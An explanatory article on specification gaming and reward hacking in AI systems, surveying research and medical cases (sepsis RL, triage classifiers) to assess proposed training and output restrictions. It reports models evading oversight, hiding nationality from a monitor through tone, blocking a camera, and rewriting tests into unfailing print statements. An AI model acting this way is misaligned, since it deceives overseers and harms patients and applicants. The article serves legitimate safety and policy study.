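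The post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on tasks where gaming did only minor harm raised the rate of successful gaming from 28% to 78% on tasks where it did serious harm. After training only on tasks without oversight, the rate of gaming that required the model to evade oversight rose from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for the behaviour to spread.

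The size of the effect depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned several open models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 new kinds. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

Gaming learned through RL does not clearly lead to broader misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that GPT-OSS and Kimi models trained by RL reliably gamed their rewards during training and later cheated in a chess test. The gaming spread to tasks other than coding to a limited extent, and the researchers found almost no other misalignment.

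A rule requiring supervised learning would therefore also have to control where the training examples come from. Suppose a hospital used a simulator to run the forbidden system for shortening stays, recorded 50,000 of its decisions, and trained a new model to reproduce them. The new model would comply with a supervised-only rule even though it had learned to send patients home too early. The earlier OLMo model learned in much the same way from the written reasoning of RL-trained models. A radiologist's labels, by contrast, don't normally show how to cheat a grader.

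### Short lists of moves, long sequences

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied how systems behave when they make many small choices in a row by having language models play text versions of older grid games. In each game, a visible reward guides the player and a hidden score measures whether it did what the designers intended. In Boat Race, for example, the player should complete laps of a track but earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can collect points by stepping on and off one tile.

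The player has only four moves at each step, which satisfies a strict limit on each output. But over a 50-step game, those moves can form about 10³⁰ sequences. Limiting each output therefore does little to constrain a system whose reward depends on the whole sequence.

Çağatan and Zhao used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. In Boat Race, the two largest models settled on the back-and-forth exploit. Their visible reward reached about 22, while their hidden score stayed near 0 out of a possible 50 or so. In a second game, where taking a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score.

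The untrained models showed no such gap, so RL produced it. But those models also scored close to the minimum in every game, so they had little opportunity to cheat. Among larger models not trained on these games, the one with the most explicit reasoning was not the worst. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and had a hidden score of 48, while GPT-5-mini used the exploit and scored 13.

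Standard adjustments to the training did not stop the models from converging on the exploits. Çağatan and Zhao gave credit for individual steps instead of whole games, prompted the models to explore, showed them more of their own past moves, and rewarded them for varying their output. The models found the shortcut so early that they never tried the intended route, which left RL with no good behaviour to reinforce. The same training worked well in a game that changes the position of obstacles, where the visible reward matched the designers' intention. In another game with a matching reward, however, most of the models learned to walk into water, because ending the game early lost them fewer points than wandering about.

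### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a more promising method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). Ordinary RL credits an action with every reward that follows it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to.

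Under MONA, a doctor would score each proposed discharge in advance. The hospital system could still learn to make discharges that the doctor expects to free beds next week. It would have no incentive to set up a trick today that raises its reward tomorrow, because tomorrow's reward would not count towards today's decision.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments:

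- **Writing tests and code.** A language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning points for passing its own tests. Ordinary RL led it to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor code. MONA earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.
- **Deciding on loans.** A language model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. Ordinary RL led it to pass on the nationality in disguise, and MONA did not.
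- **Pushing boxes past a camera.** A simple agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The loan experiment is the closest to a narrow task, because its final output is a single decision to accept or reject. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten application. Under ordinary RL, the model got round the monitor by changing the tone. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the second step used the difference to reject the English applicant.

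The ordinary RL system scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and it almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance dropped sharply, while the MONA system's did not. An inspector who checked only that the final output was "accept" or "reject" would have missed the problem, because the cheating took place in the free text before it.

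Farquhar and colleagues did not train a supervised classifier on the same loan applications, which would have been the most useful comparison for assessing a narrow-task rule. None of the experiments described here compares a supervised classifier with an RL policy on one real high-stakes task. The loan data would make a good first trial. A classifier given nationality would learn to use it, since it perfectly predicts the recorded decisions, but removing that field would prevent this unless the other fields happened to reveal nationality.

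MONA earns less measured reward than ordinary RL almost by definition, and in the loan task it reached only about the best score possible without using nationality. It is also unlikely to find a good strategy that its overseer wouldn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol, whose Move 37 looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think better monitoring should come first.

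MONA also does not prevent single-step cheating, such as writing code that just prints the expected test answers. Its protection depends, too, on the overseer judging each step in advance. In one trial, the approval score instead came from letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan decision and scoring the result, and the system soon relearned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary.

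This result suggests that banning rewards based on observed consequences would be a better training restriction than banning RL, because the outcome depended on whether such rewards were used. The rule could still allow RL in which experts score each decision beforehand.

### Staying close to existing practice

Another approach limits how far a system can depart from familiar behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed the simplest version in *Quantilizers* (2015). A quantilizer ranks a collection of ordinary actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the original collection. If one ordinary action in 10,000 is an exploit, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% will pick an exploit at most 1% of the time. A system that searches long enough for the highest score will pick one almost every time.

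When the score is reliable, choosing from the top 1% gives a worse result than taking the highest-scoring option. In the earlier model with normally distributed values and errors, a choice from the top 1% has an average true value of 1.88, compared with 2.29 for the highest-scoring of 1,000 options. The guarantee also weakens over successive choices. After three separate choices from the top 1%, a harmful sequence could be up to a million times as likely as under ordinary behaviour.

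Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, developed a related limit for RL and tested it in simulations. They begin with an existing policy, under which the proxy and the true reward have a correlation *r*. They say that reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the existing policy. Their method subtracts a penalty that grows as the new policy visits situations, or takes actions in them, that were rare before. They prove that

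gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

with both gains in standard deviations under the existing policy. To find χ², take every situation and action the new policy visits, work out how many times as often it visits them as the existing policy did, average these ratios over its visits, and subtract 1. If *r* is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the square root comes to 0.6. A proxy gain of one standard deviation then guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation, but a proxy gain below 0.6 guarantees nothing.

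The simulations covered traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose. In the traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars earned a reward for raising the average speed. Under ordinary RL, these cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The proxy reward in the pandemic simulation left out the political damage from restrictions. The one in the glucose simulation put saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health.

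| True reward (higher is better) | Existing policy | RL on the proxy, no limit | Limit on actions | Limit on situations visited | RL on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, thousands | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose, thousands | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In every simulation, unrestricted RL did far worse than the existing policy. RL with the limit on situations visited did better than the existing policy, achieving 86% of the possible improvement for glucose and 84% for traffic, but only 21% for the pandemic.

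Language-model training usually limits a policy by keeping each action close to the original policy's choice. This limit did not improve glucose control and barely helped in the pandemic experiment. Repeatedly giving slightly less insulin can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, even though each dose changes only a little. A limit on the situations the policy visits penalises those dangerous glucose levels directly.

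These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method's results at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward. A hospital would not have the true reward; if it did, it would have used it for training. Their theory suggests a strength, but it depends on the correlation *r*, which the hospital would have to estimate. The method also needs a reasonable existing policy and a record of the situations that policy leads to.

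### Penalising the exploit directly

If developers know how a system will cheat, they can subtract points for it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a test of this in a five-by-five grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. A sensor rewarded the agent for every cell that did not look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug earned as much reward as removing it. An agent trained only on this reward covered two pieces and put none in the bin. Osei then subtracted two points for each piece that the agent covered or was still carrying at the end. An agent trained with this penalty covered nothing and put two of the four pieces in the bin, and its final sensor reading was the same as the first agent's.

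The penalty can be exact in this small world. Osei proves that the gain in the sensor reading always equals the number of pieces delivered plus the number covered or still held by the agent. By that count, the new agent finished while still holding one piece, although Osei says it did not abandon pieces in this way.

The penalty wasn't enough by itself, either. Osei also filled half of each of the new agent's training batches with demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's cleaning got worse again. The experiment used a single layout, and the proof works because Osei knew every possible way to cheat.

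Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tried to penalise cheating without listing the exploits. They trained two small language models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests used to mark their work. At first the models rewrote the tests but still failed them, so they turned to solving the problems honestly. Most of the problems were too hard, and after about 25 training steps the models went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail.

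The models returned to cheating because they rarely earned rewards by solving problems honestly. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, one of the models kept solving them and never went back to cheating. When they limited how many correct solutions could count in each round of training, both models returned to cheating sooner. Any sector that sets its system a target it can rarely reach by legitimate means may face the same problem.

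To counter the cheating, Wu and Tang compared the model's internal activity on pairs of sentences, only one of which described taking a shortcut. They used the difference to measure "shortcut" activity and reduced the reward for attempts that scored above average. They report that this suppressed cheating more reliably than altering the model's internal activity while it wrote its answers. But they also point out that it is generally simpler to deny a model permission to change the tests. For the hospital, that would mean preventing any system from changing the discharge records used to calculate its reward.

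## Can classifiers and rankers still go wrong by chasing a proxy?

A classifier trained once on fixed labels can score well and still fail patients. Its labels may measure the wrong thing, or it may predict the right labels for a bad reason, known as a shortcut. People may change their behaviour to suit it, or its output may change the outcome it predicts. Of these, only shortcuts are clearly specification gaming in a model that is never retrained. Effects on outcomes become specification gaming once developers retrain or select a model on results that it influenced.

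### Labels that measure the wrong thing

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) points out that decision-makers care about things like disease or future job performance, but a model has to predict a label that some dataset already contains. In an example from *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), a company that wants to hire good employees trains its model on performance-review scores because nobody can measure employee quality directly, and often no better label exists.

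Random errors in the labels do limited harm, but when the errors are systematic, a model can predict the label accurately and still be wrong about the outcome it stands for. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) uses the example of rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. Suppose 30% of the people released in each of two districts reoffend, but police catch 50% of the reoffenders in one district and 20% in the other. The rearrest rates are then 15% and 6%. A model that forecast rearrest perfectly would rate people in the first district as two and a half times as risky, although the true risks are equal. Past health spending can mislead in the same way when used as a proxy for the need for care.

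It is more accurate to call this a badly chosen objective than specification gaming, because the developers trained the model to predict rearrests and it does so without exploiting a loophole. It might still count as specification gaming under the broad definition that Krakovna and colleagues use, since the model satisfies its objective as written. Neither a ban on RL nor a short list of outputs would correct the objective.

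### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, it could make fairly good predictions while using little information about the patients' lungs.

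Standard tests miss such shortcuts because developers usually test on a random part of the same data, where the token is just as informative. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations and passed a test on similar images. When the researchers removed the link between shape and location, the network did no better than guessing.

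This is specification gaming by a supervised model. Training favours the shortcut because it lowers the loss, even though the designers wanted something else. Geirhos and colleagues link shortcuts to reward hacking in RL, citing a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. A classifier is safer in one way than an RL agent, because it can exploit only patterns already in its data. The pneumonia model, for example, couldn't put tokens on scans to make its task easier.

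Newer and larger models still have the problem. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong and colleagues tested ten general models that convert tissue images into features for classifiers to use. Each medical centre stains its samples slightly differently, and all ten models strongly encoded which centre an image came from. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer type for another, other images from the same centre caused the error. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later evaluation of 20 such models found none fully robust.

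A model can encode a hospital's identity without using it, so *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends testing whether predictions change when the suspected cue changes and the clinical content does not. One such cue is the chest drain, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A classifier can learn to look for the drain and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a test set with 25 patients for each of the four combinations of lung condition and drain, and reports accuracy for the worst group.

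A regulator could require this kind of test, but someone first has to suspect that the classifier relies on the drain. The same study used a language model for that step. The language model rated 120 of the image features for how likely they were to be spurious, without seeing any labels for drains.

### People who adapt to the classifier

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this problem as a game between a Jury, which designs a classifier, and a Contestant, who wants a good result from it. A true rule *h* gives each applicant *x* the value +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The game has two moves:

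1. The Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which also answers +1 or −1.
2. The Contestant sees *f* and may change the applicant's features from *x* to Δ(*x*), at a cost *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*)).

The Jury's payoff is the probability that *f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h*(*x*), so it wants its decision on an applicant's changed features to match the correct label for the original ones. The Contestant's payoff is the average of *f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*)), where *c* is the cost of changing features. Acceptance raises *f* from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, so a rejected applicant will change features whenever doing so secures acceptance at a cost below 2.

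Their example is a school that uses the number of books in a home to predict how well a child will do. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.02. If the school accepts homes with more than 100, every family with at least two books will buy enough to qualify. If it demands 200, only families that started with more than 100 will find it worth buying enough to qualify. The school then classifies everyone correctly, but a family with 120 books has to buy 80 that it doesn't want, and the Jury's payoff does not include this waste.

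Hardt and colleagues show how to efficiently learn a near-optimal classifier when the cost of gaming it has a simple form, such as the price of buying books. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little. They don't think secrecy is a robust alternative, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions.

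When borrowers adjust their applications to get a better score, people are gaming the classifier, so it isn't specification gaming by the AI system. Borrowers have the same reason to do this whether the lender trained its scoring model by supervised learning or by RL.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write *D*(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. The model's performative risk is its average loss ℓ on the data that its own use produces:

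PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ)

A performatively optimal model makes this risk as small as possible. A performatively stable model θₛ meets a different condition:

θₛ minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)] over θ, with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₛ)

Here the data stay fixed at those that θₛ produces, and no other model fits them better, so retraining on them returns θₛ.

A version of their coin-flip example shows how the two conditions differ. Suppose that 60% of one group of borrowers and 40% of another would miss a payment if the bank charged everyone the same interest rate. The bank instead sets rates according to the model's scores. Every 10 points above 50% in a group's score raises the share of the group that misses a payment by 3 points, and every 10 points below 50% lowers it by 3.

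| Model | Predicted risk, two groups | Actual missed payments | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the bank used scores | 60%, 40% | 63%, 37% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 64.3%, 35.7% | 64.3%, 35.7% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 75%, 25% | 67.5%, 32.5% | 0.225 |

With repeated retraining, the first group's score rises from 60% to 63%, then 63.9%, and eventually settles at 64.3%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the loss function is suitably curved and small changes to the model cause small enough changes in the data. Without those conditions, it may never settle.

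The optimal model has the lowest error even though its scores are wrong for both groups, because exaggerated scores push the groups further apart and make their outcomes easier to predict. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, note that stable models can be far from optimal and develop methods for minimising performative risk directly. Training a system this way would undermine a narrow-task rule. Although every output would still be a single risk score, the system could reduce its error by changing borrowers' lives, which is the incentive the rule is meant to remove.

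### Accurate and harmful

Suppose a model flags 100 patients as beyond help, but treatment would save 30 of them. If doctors treat everyone, 70 of the flagged patients die, so the model's precision (the share of flagged patients who die as predicted) is 70%. If the hospital stops treating flagged patients, all 100 die, and precision rises to 100% only because of the 30 avoidable deaths.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a more realistic example. A cancer centre wants to reduce overtreatment, so it reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours shorten life but respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most. They die sooner,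 and the model separates the two groups even better than before.

The usual measure of this separation is the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random patient who has the outcome higher than a random patient who does not. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means when a model divides patients into two groups and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one.

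| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

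An inspector who knows only that the AUC rose therefore can't tell whether patients are better off. Good calibration, meaning that predicted rates match actual rates, doesn't show this either. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because using it has changed nothing.

Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The excluded patients die, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. The paper also describes the reverse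 case, in which a model warns of dangerously low blood pressure, doctors prevent it, and the correct warnings look like false alarms.

There is evidence that doctors' own predictions can be self-fulfilling. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), 38 experts reviewed 1,431 patients who had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. In 913 cases, at least one expert thought that with continued life support the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of waking and leaving hospital. All the experts reviewing the case agreed on this in 227 cases, but they agreed on a chance above 10% in only 18. So probably far fewer than 913 of these patients would have survived with continued support, and nobody can find out which ones.

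Researchers can check a prognosis by studying patients whose treatment continued. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. In the first week, 24 patients lacked the pupil and corneal reflexes, which is a sign of a poor prognosis, yet 5 of them had a good outcome a year later. If doctors had withdrawn life support because of the missing reflexes alone, they would never have learned that those five predictions were wrong. No patient with two or more bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome.

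A fixed model that flags hopeless cases was rewarded in training only for matching old records, so it isn't gaming anything. The harm comes from how the hospital uses the flag. Restricting the model's authority by requiring a clinician's approval is not enough if the clinician believes the prediction, and in the cases that Elmer and colleagues reviewed, clinicians were already making the decisions. A stricter rule could forbid hospitals from withholding treatment because of a predicted outcome unless the model also estimates the outcome with treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models of this kind, though such models ideally need data from randomised trials.

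### How a ranker becomes an optimizer

A bandit learner is a simple kind of RL system. For each case, it chooses an action and receives the reward for that action, but doesn't find out what rewards the other actions would have produced. Unlike a full RL system, it doesn't account for how its choice affects later cases. Perdomo and colleagues point out that any performative prediction problem can be recast as a bandit or RL problem.

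A hospital could accidentally build a bandit algorithm, a system that learns from the results of its own choices. Suppose its ranker orders the day's scans, the radiologist has time to open only the top half, and the hospital retrains the ranker every night on which scans led to an urgent finding. The ordering is the action and the findings are the reward. This feedback loop develops over several weeks, even though each night's training is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed file and each output is only an ordered list.

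The ranker may also learn something false. Suppose 10% of chest scans and 10% of abdominal scans show an emergency, but on the first day the chest scans happen to come first and the abdominal scans go unopened. If the file counts an unopened scan as having no urgent finding, it will show a rate of 10% for chest scans and 0% for abdominal scans. A ranker trained on that file will put chest scans first again the next day, and the emergencies in the abdominal scans will never enter the data.

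Recommendation systems have a similar problem. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a simulation in which a system shows a user its top-ranked items and learns from the clicks. The user's interest in an item grows after a click and shrinks without one. The researchers compared five learning methods, and those that deliberately explored narrowed the user's interests at different speeds. Adding new items was an effective remedy.

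So far the ranker has no incentive to favour days on which its task is easier. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* how developers can introduce such an incentive without changing the objective. In their supervised test, a model had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict on the next round, so a model could reduce its later errors by making a larger error now.

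Models trained in the ordinary way almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then trained several models side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with altered copies of the best. In large groups, this selection often produced models that made the bad guess. No model was trained to look ahead, but those that happened to make their own future easier scored better and were copied.

The same effect appeared in a simulated news service, where a small classifier chose the top article and users' interests shifted towards what they saw. Selecting among 20 copies of the classifier raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users faster and by more. When compared at the same accuracy, selection caused extra change only above about 60% accuracy, so weak models did not benefit from changing users. The simulation assumed that articles change readers, so it shows what selection does with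 such an effect, not how large the effect is in real life.

A vendor might do something similar by trying 20 versions of a triage model in different hospitals and keeping those with the best live results. Suppose two of the versions are identical and flag hopeless cases, but only one of the two hospitals stops treating flagged patients. The vendor will measure 100% precision at that hospital, because all the flagged patients died, and 70% at the other, so it will keep the version from the hospital that stopped treatment.

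Krueger and colleagues call this a specification problem. The selection process rewards a way of scoring well that nobody intended. They tried moving the models between environments so that no model could benefit from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. The consequence-invariant training that Bengio and colleagues propose would rule out this kind of retraining and selection, but Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a model that never changes will fall behind as patients and treatments change.

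### Many small decisions, one shared error

Supporters of a narrow-task rule can reply that these failures are milder than an agent's because they are easier to measure, each decision can do only limited harm, and the system does not plan. The point about planning is largely right. A fixed scan sorter can't work out a series of steps, as the simulated cars did when they blocked motorway on-ramps to raise the average speed. Even the models that Krueger and colleagues selected found their trick without planning it.

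These failures are harder to measure than the reply suggests. In *Mask of Truth*, researchers hid parts of medical images and checked whether classifiers could still reach a diagnosis. They found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but no sign of any in glaucoma detection, where a shortcut can lie inside the relevant part of the eye. Self-fulfilling predictions are even harder to measure, because the usual scores improve when patients die as predicted. A trial that randomly assigns some hospital units to use the model would reveal these deaths, but Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials can take years.

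A limit on the harm from each decision does not rule out a large total, because many decisions can go wrong together. Suppose that 1,000 patients a year have a certain emergency, and a sorter has a 1% chance of missing each one. If the errors are independent, it will miss about 10 patients a year, and will miss more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If all the errors have a single cause, such as a new scanner that every hospital installs at once, it might miss none for 99 years and all 1,000 in the hundredth, which would be a disaster even though the average is still 10 a year.

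Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that when decision-makers train their models on the same data, the same people are more likely to get a bad result from all of them. Results for systems built on a shared general-purpose model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate for each user alone.

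Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics have exaggerated the danger of sharing an algorithm. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will go without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect. The argument about jobs doesn't apply to medical scans, because the number of correct diagnoses isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when each decision depends on a fixed score threshold, a person is more likely to pass at least one if the algorithms differ than if they are all the same.

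The best protection is probably a second model that makes different mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work showing that equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, so such a model often exists. A narrow-task rule wouldn't require hospitals to use a second model, and it could lead more hospitals to rely on the same one if regulators approved only a few classifiers.

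## What has happened in medicine?

Developers cannot let an RL system learn by trying out treatments on patients, because some treatments could kill them. Most use offline RL instead, in which a system learns from records of doctors' past decisions and their outcomes. Researchers usually test these systems on old records too, according to *OVISS*, an appraisal of one such study by the intensive-care review site The Bottom Line. A system trained this way can't discover an exploit by experimenting, as the models in the boat-race game did, but it can still find a pattern in the records that only looks like success.

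### Learning to treat sepsis from old records

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. If blood pressure falls dangerously low, the patient is in septic shock, and doctors give fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm, and doctors vary in how much they give and when.

The best-known attempt to improve these decisions with RL was the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and its reward depended on whether the patient survived. The researchers concluded that its choices were better on average than the doctors'.

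Survival is about as good a proxy as medicine has, but a system rewarded for survival in old records can still learn to recommend strange treatments. Doctors don't assign doses at random, which can cause a problem statisticians call confounding. Suppose doctors give a high dose to the 100 sickest patients, of whom 60 die, and a low dose to 100 others, of whom 20 die. The high dose helps, since 75 of the sickest would have died on the low one. But survival is 40% on the high dose and 80% on the low dose. If the records don't show what made the first group sicker, the system will recommend the low dose for everyone, and 15 more of the sickest patients will die.

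Options that doctors rarely chose cause a different problem. If doctors left only two patients of a certain kind untreated and both happened to live, the records show 100% survival without treatment. A system that compares 25 options for hundreds of kinds of patient will find many such flukes, and it picks whichever option has the highest estimate. This regressional failure is worst for the options with the least data.

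Testing on old records may not expose these mistakes, because few patients received every treatment that the system would have chosen. If doctors have a 90% chance of agreeing with the system at each decision, only 8% of patients' records will match its advice for 24 decisions in a row (0.9²⁴). The estimate of how well the advice works then depends mostly on that small group.

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski, warned about hidden factors and small matching groups. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's advice for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned optimal treatment.

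### An RL system with two options

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) gave their system, OVISS, far fewer options. Doctors usually treat septic shock with a vasopressor called norepinephrine and may add a second, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays low. No randomised trial has identified the best time to add it. OVISS recommended either starting vasopressin or waiting, once an hour for up to 120 hours, but did not choose a dose.

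The researchers trained it on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals using fitted Q-iteration. This method starts with an ordinary regression that predicts the next reward from the patient's condition and the choice made. It then adds the best reward predicted for later hours to each recorded reward, fits the regression again and repeats. Each round is supervised learning on a fixed dataset, but the whole procedure counts as RL because its target includes the rewards of the best future choices.

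Doctors at 227 other US hospitals had given vasopressin to 31% of 10,217 patients. The system would have given it to 87%, usually earlier and while the patient was on a lower dose of norepinephrine. When the doctor's choice matched the system's, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower than when it did not. For a patient with a 40% chance of dying, odds that much lower would mean a 35% chance.

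That would be a large benefit if the advice caused it. However, Kalimouttou and colleagues note that doctors who start vasopressin early may be watching their patients more closely. The records also left out the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control. They calculate that a hidden factor could explain the whole association if it changed both the chance of following the rule and the chance of dying by a factor of about 1.46, which is not a very large effect. But they also ran checks designed to reveal a spurious result, such as whether agreement with the system predicted deaths in odd-numbered hours rather than even ones, and found nothing significant.

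The reward itself deserves attention, because it included much more than survival. The Bottom Line lists the points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lower blood lactate over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure restored to the target within four hours | +1 |
| Lower organ-failure score over the next six hours | +3 |
| Less norepinephrine over the next four hours | +1 |
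| Death | −20 |

These values imply some odd trade-offs. A patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours earns 24 points for survival, the same as a patient who dies there after 44 hours (44 − 20). Discounting also shrinks the penalty for later deaths. With a discount factor of 0.99 an hour, a death at hour 120 counts as only about −6 at the start of treatment, and two early improvements in the organ-failure score would cancel it.

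The reward may also favour vasopressin whether or not it helps the patient. Adding vasopressin lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, which earns a point. The organ-failure score counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin, so swapping one drug for the other can earn three more. Nobody has shown that this explains the figure of 87%, and the lower death rate among patients treated as the system advised is some evidence against it. But the results were no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues either gave the components of the reward equal weight or used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps.

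### Which restriction would OVISS break?

OVISS satisfies an output restriction. Doctors can start vasopressin only once, so each patient has 121 possible plans: start it in one of 120 hours, or never. A classifier with 300 classes has more possible outputs. OVISS would also satisfy an authority restriction if a doctor made the final decision, so only a training restriction would forbid it.

Forbidding open-ended optimization would do little to reduce confounding. A developer could comply by training one supervised model to predict survival with vasopressin and another to predict survival without it, then recommending the option with higher predicted survival. Both models would learn from the same records as an open-ended optimizer and make many of the same mistakes. A model trained to imitate doctors would avoid this problem, but it would only reproduce existing practice, and the study was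 meant to test whether that practice could be improved.

A limit on unfamiliar choices looks more useful. The Bottom Line points out that fitted Q-iteration can select an action that no doctor took for patients in that condition, and that OVISS did not penalize this. Several of the OVISS researchers tried such a penalty in a later study, *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025). The team trained systems that chose a norepinephrine dose as well as whether to give vasopressin, and varied both the penalty and the list of allowed doses.

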